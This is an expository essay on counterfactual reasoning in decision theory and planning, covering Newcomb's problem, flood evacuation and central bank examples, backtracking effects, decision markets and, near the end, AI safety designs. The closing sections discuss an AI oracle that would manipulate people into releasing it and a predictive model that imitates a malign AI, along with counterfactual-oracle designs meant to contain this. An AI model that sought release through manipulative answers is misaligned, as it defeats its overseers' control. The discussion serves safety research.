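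U(act) = Σ P(if I did the act, the outcome would follow) × value of the outcome

In his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis used a list of dependency hypotheses. Each says how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does:

U(act) = Σ P(hypothesis) × value of (act and hypothesis)

In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Gallow shows that the two formulas agree when there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce, and when outcomes include the act and everything the agent values.

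Hedden's first objection, as Gallow reports it, uses a case in which you want a window broken and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you make the effort to throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the result you want, so a theory that tells you to cause good results would seem to favour throwing. Gallow answers that causal decision theory is about influence. The window will break whether or not you throw, so you should save your energy.

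Lewis's formula can count your enjoyment of an act itself, because it assigns a value to the act together with each hypothesis. This answers another objection, that a theory about effects might ignore your enjoyment of a walk before dinner because the walk doesn't cause itself. Suppose the walk is worth 2, cake at dinner is worth 2, and you have an even chance of cake whatever you do. The walk scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and staying at home scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

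The hardest case is another bet about determinism. Q is the claim that the universe's initial state and laws together guarantee that you will choose bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 | −$1 |

If you take A, Q is almost certainly true and you gain $1. If you take B, Q is false and you lose $1. Hedden argues that causal decision theory nevertheless recommends B, because Q concerns matters beyond your control and B pays more whether Q is true or false. Gallow replies that you cannot take B while Q is true, so B has no payoff in that case to compare with A's.

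If the past would have been different, causal decision theory recommends A. If a miracle would have occurred instead, the recommendation depends on p, the probability you assign to taking A. If you take B, then on Lewis's view taking A would have required a miracle, Q would still have been false, and A would have lost $10. Bet A therefore scores p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, while B scores −1, so A is better only if p is above 9/11.

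This peculiar advice comes from the miracle, not from the theory being causal, since Hedden's theory would give the same advice with the same counterfactuals. Gallow's argument is stronger here, but a smaller disagreement remains about cases where no fact settles what would have happened. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, the early formula gives the bet a score of zero, as if it were harmless. Lewis solved this by using what the chances would have been, but Hedden doubts that there would always be definite chances.

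### A program that knows its own code

A program is deterministic if its code, input and random seed are all fixed. Suppose such a program took both boxes and then tries to compute what it would have got by taking only one. If it must hold fixed every law as well as its code, input and working hardware, no background conditions lead it to take only one box, so the question is infeasible and the backtracking answer is undefined. A more detailed self-model makes this more likely, because each fact about itself that the program holds fixed removes a way it could have acted differently.

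The program can get an answer by letting something vary:

| What may differ | Prediction | Payoff for one box |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | no answer |
| A hardware fault during the choice | both boxes | $0 |
| The code that the predictor examined | one box | $1,000,000 |

These are the slip and the disposition from the earlier model. If we allow the code to vary, we also have to decide which other programs count as close to this one. Similarity of text is a poor guide, because changing one character can alter everything a program does.

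Conditional probability has a related problem before the choice. An agent can know its own code without yet knowing what the code will output, so while it is still calculating, it can give both options a positive probability. But if it proves that it will take both boxes, P(one box) becomes zero and the expected payoff given one box is undefined.

Lewis considered a similar gap in his own formula and, as Gallow reports, replied that a rational agent never lets such a probability fall quite to zero. For the program, the remaining probability might represent a hardware fault. Taking one box would then be evidence of a fault, not of a different program. The predictor would have expected the program to take both boxes, so the evidential payoff for one box would be $0. The answer would therefore depend on a tiny probability that the program had no other use for.

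Treating "if I take one box" as an ordinary logical "if" doesn't help either. *Decision theory* quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman on some butter that somebody ate yesterday and never heated. In plain logic, any conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so it is true both that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F and that it wouldn't have. A program that has proved it won't take one box could likewise conclude both that taking one box would pay a million and that it would pay nothing.

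Intervention always gives an answer, but the designer must choose where to intervene. *Decision theory* describes three places: the act, the physical machinery that produces the act, and the output of the abstract computation that the machinery carries out. Setting the act does not change the prediction. Setting the machinery changes the prediction if the predictor scans that machinery. Setting the computation's output also changes the output of everything else that runs the same computation, including an accurate simulation inside the predictor.

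The last two differ if two copies of the program play a prisoner's dilemma on separate machines. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Setting one machine's act or machinery doesn't affect the other machine, so defecting is better by 2 if the other copy cooperates and by 1 if it defects. Setting the shared output changes what both copies do, so each gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

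| Where the program intervenes | Newcomb's problem, with a scan | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | both boxes | defect |
| Its machinery | one box | defect |
| The computation's output | one box | cooperate |

All three are still interventions, because they change nothing causally upstream of the point of intervention. If a cautious developer wrote the program, making its machinery reckless by intervention leaves the developer cautious, whereas a backtracking counterfactual might imply that the developer was reckless too.

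To intervene on the computation, the designer must decide which other systems run "the same" computation, which is hard because no general procedure can tell whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. One commenter on the essay would prefer to compare the physical processes and leave out the abstract computation. Another difficulty is that the output is a mathematical fact. Setting it to "one box" when the code really gives "both" contradicts that fact, and the causal graph doesn't determine which other mathematical facts should change with it.

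Intervening on the machinery is easier to interpret because a designer can do it. If she installs a one-boxing program before the scan, the predictor puts the million in the box and the program collects it. If she installs the same program after the scan, the program gets an empty box.

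## Questions about plans

People also ask counterfactual questions to decide whether a plan is worth keeping, and an adviser that picks the wrong reading can give disastrous advice. Take an invented example. A town on a river usually evacuates only in severe floods. The number of deaths depends on the weather and on whether the town evacuates:

| | Evacuation | No evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flood | 20 | 100 |
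| Dry day | 1 | 0 |

Last night there was a severe flood, the town evacuated and 20 people died. The council asks an AI adviser how many would have died if everyone had stayed.

The interventional answer holds the flood fixed and removes the evacuation, so 100 people die. The backtracking answer holds fixed the town's habit of evacuating in severe floods. If the town didn't evacuate, the day was probably dry, and nobody dies. An adviser that compared the 20 actual deaths with the backtracking answer of zero would tell the council to abandon the evacuation plan, even though it had just saved 80 lives.

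Backtracking can give a different answer. The town usually, but not always, evacuates in floods, so its officials must sometimes miss one. If the scope includes the officials' alertness but not the weather, the backtracking answer is also 100. But the council would have to know to ask for that scope, whereas the interventional reading holds the weather fixed by default.

Planning depends on claims about what each option would bring about. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, calls these "deliberative counterfactuals" and argues that nobody can plan rationally without the causal knowledge behind them. In an example he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. The cook needs to know both how likely the sixth egg is to be bad and that breaking a bad egg into the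 bowl would ruin the other five.

Shaffer doubts that there is any coherent way to assign probabilities to such claims, and concludes that decision theory is a poor model of planning. His doubt is less of a problem for someone who has a structural causal model, though getting the model is the hard part. The probability of "if we stayed, 100 people would die" is the total probability, in that model, of the backgrounds in which staying leads to 100 deaths.

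### Plans that people adopt for a reason

The town's records would mislead anyone who read them without a causal model. Suppose a severe flood follows 10% of storm warnings. Officials evacuate in 90% of severe floods, and on 1% of the other days with a warning. These are the average deaths per warning:

| | On days when officials did this | If officials did this after every warning |
|---|---|---|
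| Evacuate | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| Don't evacuate | 1.1 | 10 |

The left column comes from conditioning. Evacuations look deadly there because most of them happen in floods. Statisticians call this confounding, since the flood causes both the evacuation and the deaths. The right column comes from intervening, which breaks the link between the weather and the decision. It shows that evacuating after every warning is much safer than never evacuating.

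Central banks produce the same pattern. Suppose inflation would be 6% in some years and 2% in others if the bank did nothing. The bank foresees the high-inflation years and raises interest rates, which lowers inflation to 4%. In the records, inflation is 4% after a rate rise and 2% otherwise, so rate rises seem to cause inflation. For a high-inflation year, the interventional answer to "What if the bank hadn't raised rates?" is 6%. The backtracking answer is 2%, because the bank would have left rates alone only if it had expected low inflation.

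The town's problem is easier to fix than the bank's. The town's records show which days had floods, so an analyst can compare flood days with each other and find 20 deaths with an evacuation and 100 without. The bank's forecasts may be secret, and an analyst who can't see them can't make the equivalent comparison. More years of data on rates and inflation won't help if the bank always acts on what it foresees.

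### What surgery leaves out

The interventional reading has its own weakness when the antecedent is "everyone adopts the plan". Suppose 1,000 people live near the river, and anyone who stays at home in a severe flood has a 10% chance of dying. When officials order an evacuation, 810 people leave and 190 refuse. Nineteen of those who stay drown and one person dies on the road, which gives the 20 deaths in the table.

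If we intervene to make everyone leave, the only death is the one on the road. But the intervention overrides each person's decision without changing the reasons for it. Suppose 100 of the 190 who refused have no car and the other 90 don't trust the officials. In the imagined flood, they all leave anyway, still without cars and still distrustful. One death is correct for that situation, but the council can't bring that situation about by voting for "everyone leaves".

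How people came to leave can also affect the next evacuation. If the police dragged them out, perhaps 400 people would refuse to leave the next time, and 41 would die. If neighbours persuaded them, the next evacuation might go better than the last. Setting "everyone leaves" to true doesn't distinguish between these histories.

The central bank has a similar difficulty. Workers who hear that rates have gone up may conclude that the bank expects inflation, and ask for higher pay. They wouldn't if they knew the rise was a clerk's typing error. Their reaction is an effect of the rate rise, so an interventional answer has to include it. But "set the rate to 5%" doesn't specify what explanation workers hear for the rise.

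Backtracking accounts for how the plan came to be adopted, but it may attribute the effects of other things to the plan. A town where everybody has a car and trusts the officials is probably richer and better governed, and may also have higher flood walls. If fewer people would die in a flood there, the evacuation plan would be only part of the reason.

### Pulling a lever

A better approach is to intervene on something that a particular person or body can actually set, such as a vote, a law or a subsidy, and let the model work out who adopts the plan. For the council, the calculation has three steps:

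1. Update the background on everything known today, including who refused to leave last time and why.
2. Replace the equation for the lever with the proposed value, such as "free buses run during every evacuation".
3. Keep all the other equations, including those for how people respond, and solve the model forward in time.

With free buses, the 100 people without cars leave and the 90 who distrust the officials stay. Nine of those who stay drown and one person dies on the road, so the plan halves the deaths from 20 to 10. A single death would be a better result, but the council can achieve this one by buying buses.

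The method is interventional, so supposing that the council bought buses doesn't change last night's weather. It also avoids most of the problems with assuming that everyone adopts the plan, because the model predicts adoption instead. The council can compare possible actions by their effects and costs.

The planner still has to choose carefully which variable to set. Setting a law to "passed" leaves voters' opinions unchanged, and people may be less willing to obey a law that most of them oppose. The model needs an equation that connects obedience to support, or the planner should intervene earlier, on a campaign that might win support. A good guide is to set the variable that the person asking would control. A council member controls only her own vote, so for her the plan's effects include the chance that the law is voted down.

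The adviser's forecast can also be a cause. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on using markets to make decisions, points to research on "performative" predictions, which influence the events they predict. If the adviser announces that only 10 people will die, some residents may decide it's safe to stay home. The model should then include publishing the forecast as part of the plan.

### Policies that change people's circumstances

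Some plans work by changing people's circumstances and leaving the choice to them. Peña (2026) argues in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* that backtracking counterfactuals suit these cases. His example is a company whose employees may work in the office or at home. Working at home affects their productivity directly, and indirectly by changing how much they collaborate with colleagues.

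Interventional methods separate these influences by setting variables. The natural direct effect is the average change in productivity if everyone moved from the office to home but collaborated as much as they would have in the office. The natural indirect effect is the average change if everyone stayed in the office but collaborated as much as they would have at home. The total effect is the average change if everyone moved from the office to home and their collaboration changed as a result.

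Peña defines a backtracking version of each. He starts with employees who now work in the office, draws new circumstances for each of them from the backtracking conditional, and solves the unchanged equations. He then averages the change in productivity over only those draws that meet a condition:

- For the backtracking direct effect, the employee now works at home but collaborates as much as before.
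- For the backtracking indirect effect, she still works in the office but collaborates as much as she originally would have at home.
- For the backtracking total effect, she now works at home, whatever happens to her collaboration.

The new circumstances may also affect productivity in other ways. An employee who starts working at home because her father is ill may be less productive wherever she works. The interventional effects leave this out because they hold her circumstances fixed.

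His numerical example has three equations, which we can apply to the office. X is 1 for working at home, M is 1 for frequent collaboration, and Y is productivity:

- X := U_X
- M := X if U_M = 0, and 1 − X if U_M = 1
- Y := X + M + U_Y

Each background variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so half the employees collaborate more at home and half collaborate less. In the new circumstances, half of the office employees switch to working at home, 90% of employees are the kind who collaborate less at home, and the average of U_Y falls from 0.5 to 0.15. In a variant, the average of U_Y rises to 0.85 instead.

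| Effect on productivity | Interventional | Backtracking | Backtracking, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Indirect | 0 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Total | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The total effect of 0.25 has three parts. Working at home adds 1. Among those who switch, the fall in average collaboration from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts 0.4, and the fall in U_Y subtracts another 0.35. A company that used the interventional figure of 1 to predict the effect of these new circumstances would expect four times the actual gain.

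The indirect effect differs for another reason. Most employees who meet the condition collaborate little now and would collaborate more at home. Their gain is 0.8, while the average across the whole office is zero. Subtracting the loss of 0.35 leaves a net gain of 0.45.

Peña proposes reading the backtracking conditional as a policy. A company might subsidise home offices, offer flexible childcare or change its commuting benefits. Each policy would alter employees' circumstances differently, so each gets its own conditional, and the company can compare the effects before choosing. He therefore regards the effect's dependence on the conditional as a feature, not a limitation. When the company can't settle on one conditional, he suggests reporting the smallest and largest effects across the plausible ones.

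This reading makes the conditional easier to check, because a company can run a childcare scheme in one office and see what changes, whereas nobody can observe how a worker's skill would have differed in another history. The company still can't tell exactly who switched because of the scheme, since some employees would have switched anyway. Once the conditional describes a scheme that the company chooses to run, the scheme is an intervention. The calculation backtracks from working at home to the employees' circumstances, but it runs forward from the company's decision.

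Peña also acknowledges that each effect is an average over only the people who respond in a particular way. Suppose a home-office subsidy persuades 10% of employees to switch and each becomes 2 units more productive, while a childcare scheme persuades 60%, who gain 1 unit each. The subsidy has the larger backtracking total effect. But if nobody else's productivity changes, the childcare scheme raises average productivity across the office by 0.6 units and the subsidy raises it by 0.2.

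For a company that cares about everyone, his "circumstances effect" is more useful, because it averages over all the employees now in the office, whether or not they switch. With the original numbers, it is 0.15. He divides this kind of total into three channels. Here, 0.5 comes from where people work, 0 from changes in collaboration, and −0.35 directly from their new circumstances. He also defines versions for the whole workforce, including people who already work at home.

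Peña proves that the total effects in the two families match if the new circumstances have the same overall distribution as the old ones, and if the background variables are independent and change independently. For the direct and indirect effects to match, he also assumes a yes-or-no mediator (here, collaboration) whose background variable is equally likely to take either value. The assumption about the distribution will rarely hold for a real policy, because the point of offering childcare is to have fewer employees without it. Peña also gives his own counterexample to von Kügelgen and colleagues' lemma, which equated symmetry with matching marginals.

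A plan can combine new circumstances with a direct order. The company might subsidise home offices and also require everyone to collaborate as much as before. Peña represents this with regime variables, which here let the modeller force the level of collaboration while other circumstances change by backtracking. As he notes, the result no longer describes a response in which nobody is forced to do anything. (When the aim is instead to turn a revised past into a policy, the conditions that de Aguas and Jullum give still apply.)

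### Plans with several steps

A plan with several steps raises the further question of how many of them to set. Suppose the town must decide in the evening whether to staff its control room overnight, and in the morning, once it knows the river level, whether to evacuate. If the room is staffed, officials will notice every severe flood, but they will also evacuate unnecessarily on 10% of the other days. These are the average deaths per warning:

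| What the plan sets | Later decisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Officials follow their present habits | 2.81 |
| Every step: staff the room, then evacuate | Fixed in advance | 2.9 |
| Only the first step: staff the room | Officials decide | 2.09 |
| The decision rule: evacuate if the river passes a set level | Follow the rule | 2 |

Fixing every step is the simplest option to calculate, but here it is slightly worse than changing nothing, because the town evacuates even when the morning is dry. This option suits plans that nobody can revise, such as instructions for a spacecraft that will be out of contact.

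Fixing only the first step suits someone who controls only that step. The answer then depends on predicting what others will do later, including their mistakes. If a step helps only when a second one follows, an adviser shouldn't recommend it unless the second is likely. For example, if the town moves people to a low-lying shelter and then forgets to send the buses, those people may be worse off than if they had stayed home.

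Replacing the decision rule gives the best result here because the new rule uses the morning's information. This is still an intervention, but it changes the equation that turns the river level into a decision rather than setting the decision itself. The new rule can use only information that officials will have at the time, so it cannot be "evacuate if people would otherwise drown", even though that rule would be ideal.

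### Better treatment in hindsight

After a plan has been carried out, someone may want to know which steps should have been different. Even a short plan can have many alternatives. If a patient has had 20 therapy sessions, and each could have covered any of nine topics, a therapist could choose among almost 600,000 sequences by changing the topics of no more than three sessions.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, introduced a method for finding the best sequence of actions that differs from the actual one in at most k places. Tsirtsis develops the method in his thesis, *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). The method is interventional because it replaces the therapist's actual choices of topic with alternatives and keeps the random influences on the patient at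 whatever values we can infer from the record.

Those values are usually uncertain. After a change in session 5, the patient might improve or might not, and the best topic for session 6 depends on which. The method therefore looks for a policy, which gives a topic for every situation that could arise, and never changes more than k of them. It works backwards from the last session. Let h(s, q, c) be the best total score still available to a patient with severity s, when q sessions and c changes remain. It is the larger of two numbers:

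- Keep the actual topic: this session's score, plus the expected value of h(s′, q − 1, c)
- Switch to the best other topic: this session's score, plus the expected value of h(s′, q − 1, c − 1)

Here s′ is the severity at the next session, and its probabilities depend on the topic. If no changes remain, only the first option is available. Because the computer stores each h, it never has to list all the sequences. With five levels of severity, the therapy example takes roughly 13,500 steps.

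Tsirtsis applied the method to records from 73 people with mild to moderate depression, who had 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. A questionnaire measured their symptoms each week. With up to three changes to the therapists' choices, most patients would have done only slightly better. For about 20% of the patients, the average improvement in the total score was at least 3%. Tsirtsis suggests that the therapists' choices were almost optimal.

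For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The method often replaced sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the patient's depression began to worsen after an earlier recovery. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial told Tsirtsis this was sensible, because sessions on patterns of thought are very hard to use with someone whose symptoms are severe.

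That is encouraging, but the town's evacuation records show what could go wrong. The method assumes that nothing outside the model influenced both the therapist's choice and the patient's progress. But therapists see much more than a questionnaire score. If they chose the more active sessions for patients who already seemed ready to recover, those sessions would look better in the records than they were. The researcher's comment doesn't rule this out, because the researcher may have learned from the same kind of experience.

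The method also needs an assumption that can't be checked against data. Tsirtsis models each change in severity the way the token-level methods described earlier model a language model's choice of token. Other models would fit the same records but give different counterfactuals. He chose this one for its stability property, which says roughly that the imagined outcome should differ from the actual one only if the new action makes the actual outcome relatively less likely.

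When the patient's state consists of continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, Tsirtsis assumes invertible equations, so the record determines the random influences exactly. The best plan is then a single sequence of actions instead of a policy. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but he reports that a guided search worked efficiently on records from critical care.

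Even when the answer is correct, the best three changes for one patient depend on what happened to her, so they may be a bad rule for the next patient. Tsirtsis suggests using the results to choose cases for a clinician to review, which requires much less of them than using them as treatment advice.

### Betting on a plan

A decision market is meant to get the forecasts for a plan from people who are betting money. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines it as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each possible action, and a rule for turning the forecasts into a decision. If the decision maker doesn't take an action, traders in that action's market get their money back. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea and calls its use in government "futarchy".

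Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) describes two contracts that pay $1 if the Democrats win an election. The first is refunded unless a candidate named Platner drops out, and the second is refunded unless he stays. Traders don't need to guess whether he will drop out, so each price is a conditional probability, which the post calls "exactly what a decision maker needs".

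The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that a decision maker needs the probability given an intervention instead of a conditional probability. Suppose Tesla's board might fire Elon Musk, and traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better. They have also heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If the board fires him, the rumour is probably true, and the chair may go on to damage the company. The share price conditional on firing him could therefore be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would raise it. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made the general argument.

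In the flood example, the objection applies while traders don't know whether the flood will be severe. Suppose they bet on the number of deaths as soon as the storm warning comes out, and officials will decide in the morning, as usual. The fair prices are 18.3 deaths with an evacuation and 1.1 without, so evacuating seems to be the worse choice. If trading continues until the river gauge shows a severe flood, the prices become 20 with an evacuation and 100 without. Traders now know about the flood, so they learn nothing more about it from the decision to evacuate.

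Hanson's reply in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* is close to this. He says the bias arises when the decision depends on information that appears after traders set a price. He recommends letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the time of a decision just before making it. If the right time is uncertain, the decision maker can hold a new market at each possible time and include "wait" as an option.

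Dynomight argues that promising to obey the market doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two coins each have their own market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's always heads. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Trades on the other coin are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but someone may find out the truth about B before the markets close. If traders learn that B always lands heads, its price will rise and its contracts will pay out. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back. That possible refund gives traders a reason to pay more for B than for A.

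Bolton Bailey tried this on Manifold, a prediction site, and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the markets closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, traders had bid B far above A even though they knew A was more likely to land heads, but the prices were right by the time the markets closed.

The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hanson agrees that the early price of coin B is badly biased and that nobody should act on it. Dynomight thinks conditional markets are worth having, as long as people treat them like observational statistics. The remaining practical question is whether traders can learn everything that will influence the decision before they set the final price. They can plausibly learn the reading on a river gauge, but they are much less likely to learn the private motives of a company's chair.

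Choosing at random avoids the problem, because nothing can be inferred from a random decision, and it lets the market reward honest forecasts about every option. But the decision maker must then sometimes take an action that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains. If the town ignored the market and stayed put in 1% of severe floods, it would lose an extra 0.8 lives per flood on average. A smaller probability would save lives but make the market harder to run. To give traders the same incentive, bets on an action taken 1% of the time must pay about 100 times as much when that action is taken, so rewards vary widely and the organiser can lose a lot.

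Traders may also try to change the decision. According to *Carroll Mechanisms*, Othman and Sandholm showed that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

### Asking a model to predict a world with the plan

A language model trained to predict text can make the same mistake as the traders. Asked to continue a news report that begins "The town did not evacuate last night", a good predictor will describe a quiet night, because that is what usually follows such a sentence. The council might mistake this guess about the weather for a forecast of what would happen if it cancelled an evacuation.

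Adding the flood to the report helps because the missing evacuation is then no longer evidence of a dry day. It may still be evidence of something else, such as blocked roads. To rule that out, we could imitate a random decision by writing that the officials tossed a coin. But officials rarely decide this way, so the model may infer that the report is fiction. Suppose 1% of the flood reports in its training data were invented, and a coin toss appears in one in 10,000 real reports and one in 100 invented ones. A report with a coin toss is then about as likely to be invented as real, and the model could continue it using the conventions of a disaster story.

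*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a more general version of this trade-off. It considers using a powerful predictive model to produce plans for reducing the risks of AI, for example by asking for text from a world in which something good has happened. Asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds "simulation risk". One danger is that the model predicts text written by a malign AI, because a human has become the less likely author. The paper still argues that when the model gives a low probability to such an AI already existing, conditioning on a good outcome can be much better than just hoping for one.

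## Telling an AI to reason as if something were false

In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Stuart Armstrong asks how a juror, or an AI system, should obey an instruction to reason as if something were false. In his example, a jury in Verona must decide whether a man called RM killed Tybalt. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. RM's conviction for the brawl is spent, so the judge tells the jury to disregard what the statement implies and act as if RM had not been involved.

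Some proposed safety designs depend on which kind of counterfactual an AI computes. In these designs, the AI predicts or plans for a situation that it knows or expects to be unreal, such as one in which nobody reads its answers or its off switch has no effect.

Armstrong considers four readings of the judge's words:

- Causal: set "brawl" to false, cut it off from its causes, and keep everything the juror has observed.
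- Evidential: set "brawl" to false, cut nothing, and keep everything the juror has observed.
- Closest world: set "brawl" to false and change some of the observations to fit.
- Closest model: reason like someone who knows much less about RM.

### The conspiracy

On the causal reading, the juror supposes that RM wasn't in the brawl and must then explain why the journalist mentioned it and why the judge told the jury to ignore it. Perhaps a conspiracy put pressure on them both. But nobody would need a conspiracy to frame RM if he were guilty, so the juror concludes that he is probably innocent, which the judge clearly didn't mean. In Armstrong's view, this is a general problem with causal counterfactuals, because they need unlikely explanations for what we have observed, and those explanations have unlikely consequences.

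To check this with invented numbers, suppose 10% of defendants like RM were in the brawl and, independently, 0.1% are victims of a conspiracy. The journalist and the judge refer to the brawl if it happened or if a conspiracy makes them, and not otherwise.

If the juror cuts the model before using the evidence, only a conspiracy can explain what she heard, so its probability is 100%. Pearl's full procedure uses the evidence first, in the uncut model. There, the brawl is a much more likely explanation, and the probability of a conspiracy is 0.001 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 1%. The juror then sets the brawl to false and solves the equations again. The statement is an effect of the brawl, so it changes too, and in 99% of the imagined cases the journalist never mentions a brawl.

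So the conspiracy doesn't follow from Pearl's counterfactual. Armstrong defines the causal reading in a footnote as P(X | do(Y = y)), and the problem arises when the juror also conditions on the statement in the altered model. That calculation would be right if someone had locked RM in a cellar on the night of the brawl and the journalist still testified that he was there, because the juror should then be suspicious.

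Even then, a conspiracy is certain only because the model leaves out ordinary mistakes. If we add a 1% chance of a mix-up in the court records that misleads both the journalist and the judge, the probability of a conspiracy falls to about 9%.

### Forbidden evidence that survives the surgery

Using the evidence first removes the conspiracy, but it can defeat the purpose of the judge's instruction. Suppose everyone who joined the brawl has a bad character, as do 20% of those who didn't. That makes 28% of defendants altogether. Two causal stories fit these figures equally well. In one, brawling corrupts people, which is how Armstrong draws the arrow. In the other, only people who already have a bad character join brawls. To keep the numbers simple, we can ignore conspiracies and treat the journalist's statement as proof of the brawl. These are the probabilities that RM has a bad character:

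| What the juror does | Brawling corrupts | Bad character leads to brawling |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the journalist | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the statement, then sets "brawl" to false | 20% | 100% |
| Deletes the statement and conditions on no brawl | 20% | 20% |
| Deletes the statement and assumes nothing | 28% | 28% |

In the second story, the juror infers from the brawl that RM has a bad character, then removes the brawl but keeps that conclusion. She has followed Pearl's procedure correctly, but RM is no better off than if the judge had said nothing, because abduction carried over the inference the court wanted to exclude.

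The last two rows also differ, because ignoring evidence for a claim is not the same as assuming that the claim is false. The judge asked for both. A fair trial seems to require only ignoring the evidence, since the court has no reason to assume that RM stayed out of the brawl.

### Which way the arrows point

Armstrong has another objection, which applies no matter when the juror uses the evidence. Suppose the juror has seen a tattoo that marks RM as a member of the Montague gang, and knows that every Montague took part in the brawl. If membership led RM to take part, surgery cuts that link. The juror must then believe that RM is a Montague, that all Montagues brawled and that RM didn't, which Armstrong calls "an inelegant set of beliefs".

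But perhaps the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony. Membership is then an effect of the brawl, and the surgery leaves the link between them intact. Under Pearl's full procedure, RM would not have joined the gang and would have no tattoo. The same facts therefore give different answers about whether RM would be in the gang, depending on which way the arrow between the brawl and membership is drawn. Armstrong adds that most laws of physics work equally well backwards in time, so many arrows could go in either direction.

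The two drawings are not interchangeable, though. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* describes two causal models of an electrical circuit that give the same actual behaviour but different counterfactuals, and treats that difference as what defines a causal model. For example, a power supply drives 2 amps through a 5-ohm resistor at 10 volts. If the supply holds the voltage steady, replacing the resistor with a 10-ohm one would reduce the current to 1 amp. If it holds the current steady, the current would stay at 2 amps and the voltage would rise to 20. Swapping the resistor would show which one the supply holds steady.

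RM's case has an answer too, because he joined the gang either before the brawl or after it. But an AI that has learned only that membership, tattoos and brawling are correlated doesn't have the date, so its verdict could depend on a guess about the causal direction.

### Changing the observations or the observer

The evidential reading cuts no causal arrows, so a juror who adopts it has to explain the tattoo as well as the statement. One possible explanation is that a mad tattooist marks people in their sleep. If the juror takes that seriously, they may decide that strange things are happening in Verona and that RM could be innocent.

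A backtracking counterfactual doesn't have this problem, because the juror's observations belong only to the actual history. In the alternative history, RM is not a Montague, has no tattoo and doesn't appear in the journalist's evidence. But the result still depends on the backtracking conditional. If bad character leads to brawling, RM may have stayed away because he was a better man or because he was busy that night. The probability that he has a bad character could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which change is more plausible.

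The closest-world reading gets a similar result by negating observations directly. Armstrong suggests imagining that RM has no tattoo and that the journalist and the judge never spoke about the brawl. The juror knows this world isn't real, but it is ordinary and involves no conspirators or tattooists. Armstrong notes that the method needs a measure of distance between worlds, which he leaves for later.

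Negating observations works less well for someone who has made many of them. Suppose the juror is RM's oldest friend, watched him plan the brawl for days and has his videos of it. She would have to deny a large part of her life. Armstrong compares her with a palaeontologist who has to assume that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago instead of 66 million. Most of us can assume this easily, but it contradicts the evidence the palaeontologist has worked with throughout her career.

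His fourth reading lets such an expert use a non-expert's model. RM's friend imagines how an ordinary juror would treat an ordinary defendant, and ignores the brawl. Which simpler model to use depends on the purpose. If the date of 55 million years came from a television commentator, we may only need to imagine that the commentator is well informed. If the question is about a conspiracy of palaeontologists, the expert should set aside what she knows about her colleagues.

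One commenter on the post replies that most of the difficulty is now in this last step, because somebody still has to get a program to find the common-sense model. Another proposes a mechanical solution. The AI creates a subagent and gives it only the observations that the judge allowed. A person can't unhear testimony and may interpret later witnesses in light of it, but a developer can delete two lines from a transcript and run a language model again without them. This method gives the 28% in the last row of the table, whichever way the arrows point.

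Deletion works only if nothing else reveals the deleted fact. The judge didn't exclude the tattoo, and anyone who sees it and knows that every Montague brawled can work out what the journalist said.

### An answer that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. It can still influence the world through what it tells people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst, namely that at least one possible answer would get the oracle released and that it would prefer release to anything else. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

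1. The oracle writes down an answer, o, to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, a random device erases the answer before anyone sees it.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits until F is known and gives the oracle a score, such as −(F − o)².
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

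Let m and v be the mean and variance of F when an erasure occurs. The expected reward is −P(erasure) × [v + (m − o)²]. Nobody reads the answer o after an erasure, so o can't affect m or v, and the expected reward is highest when o = m. A manipulative answer can't increase the reward, because people see the answer only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

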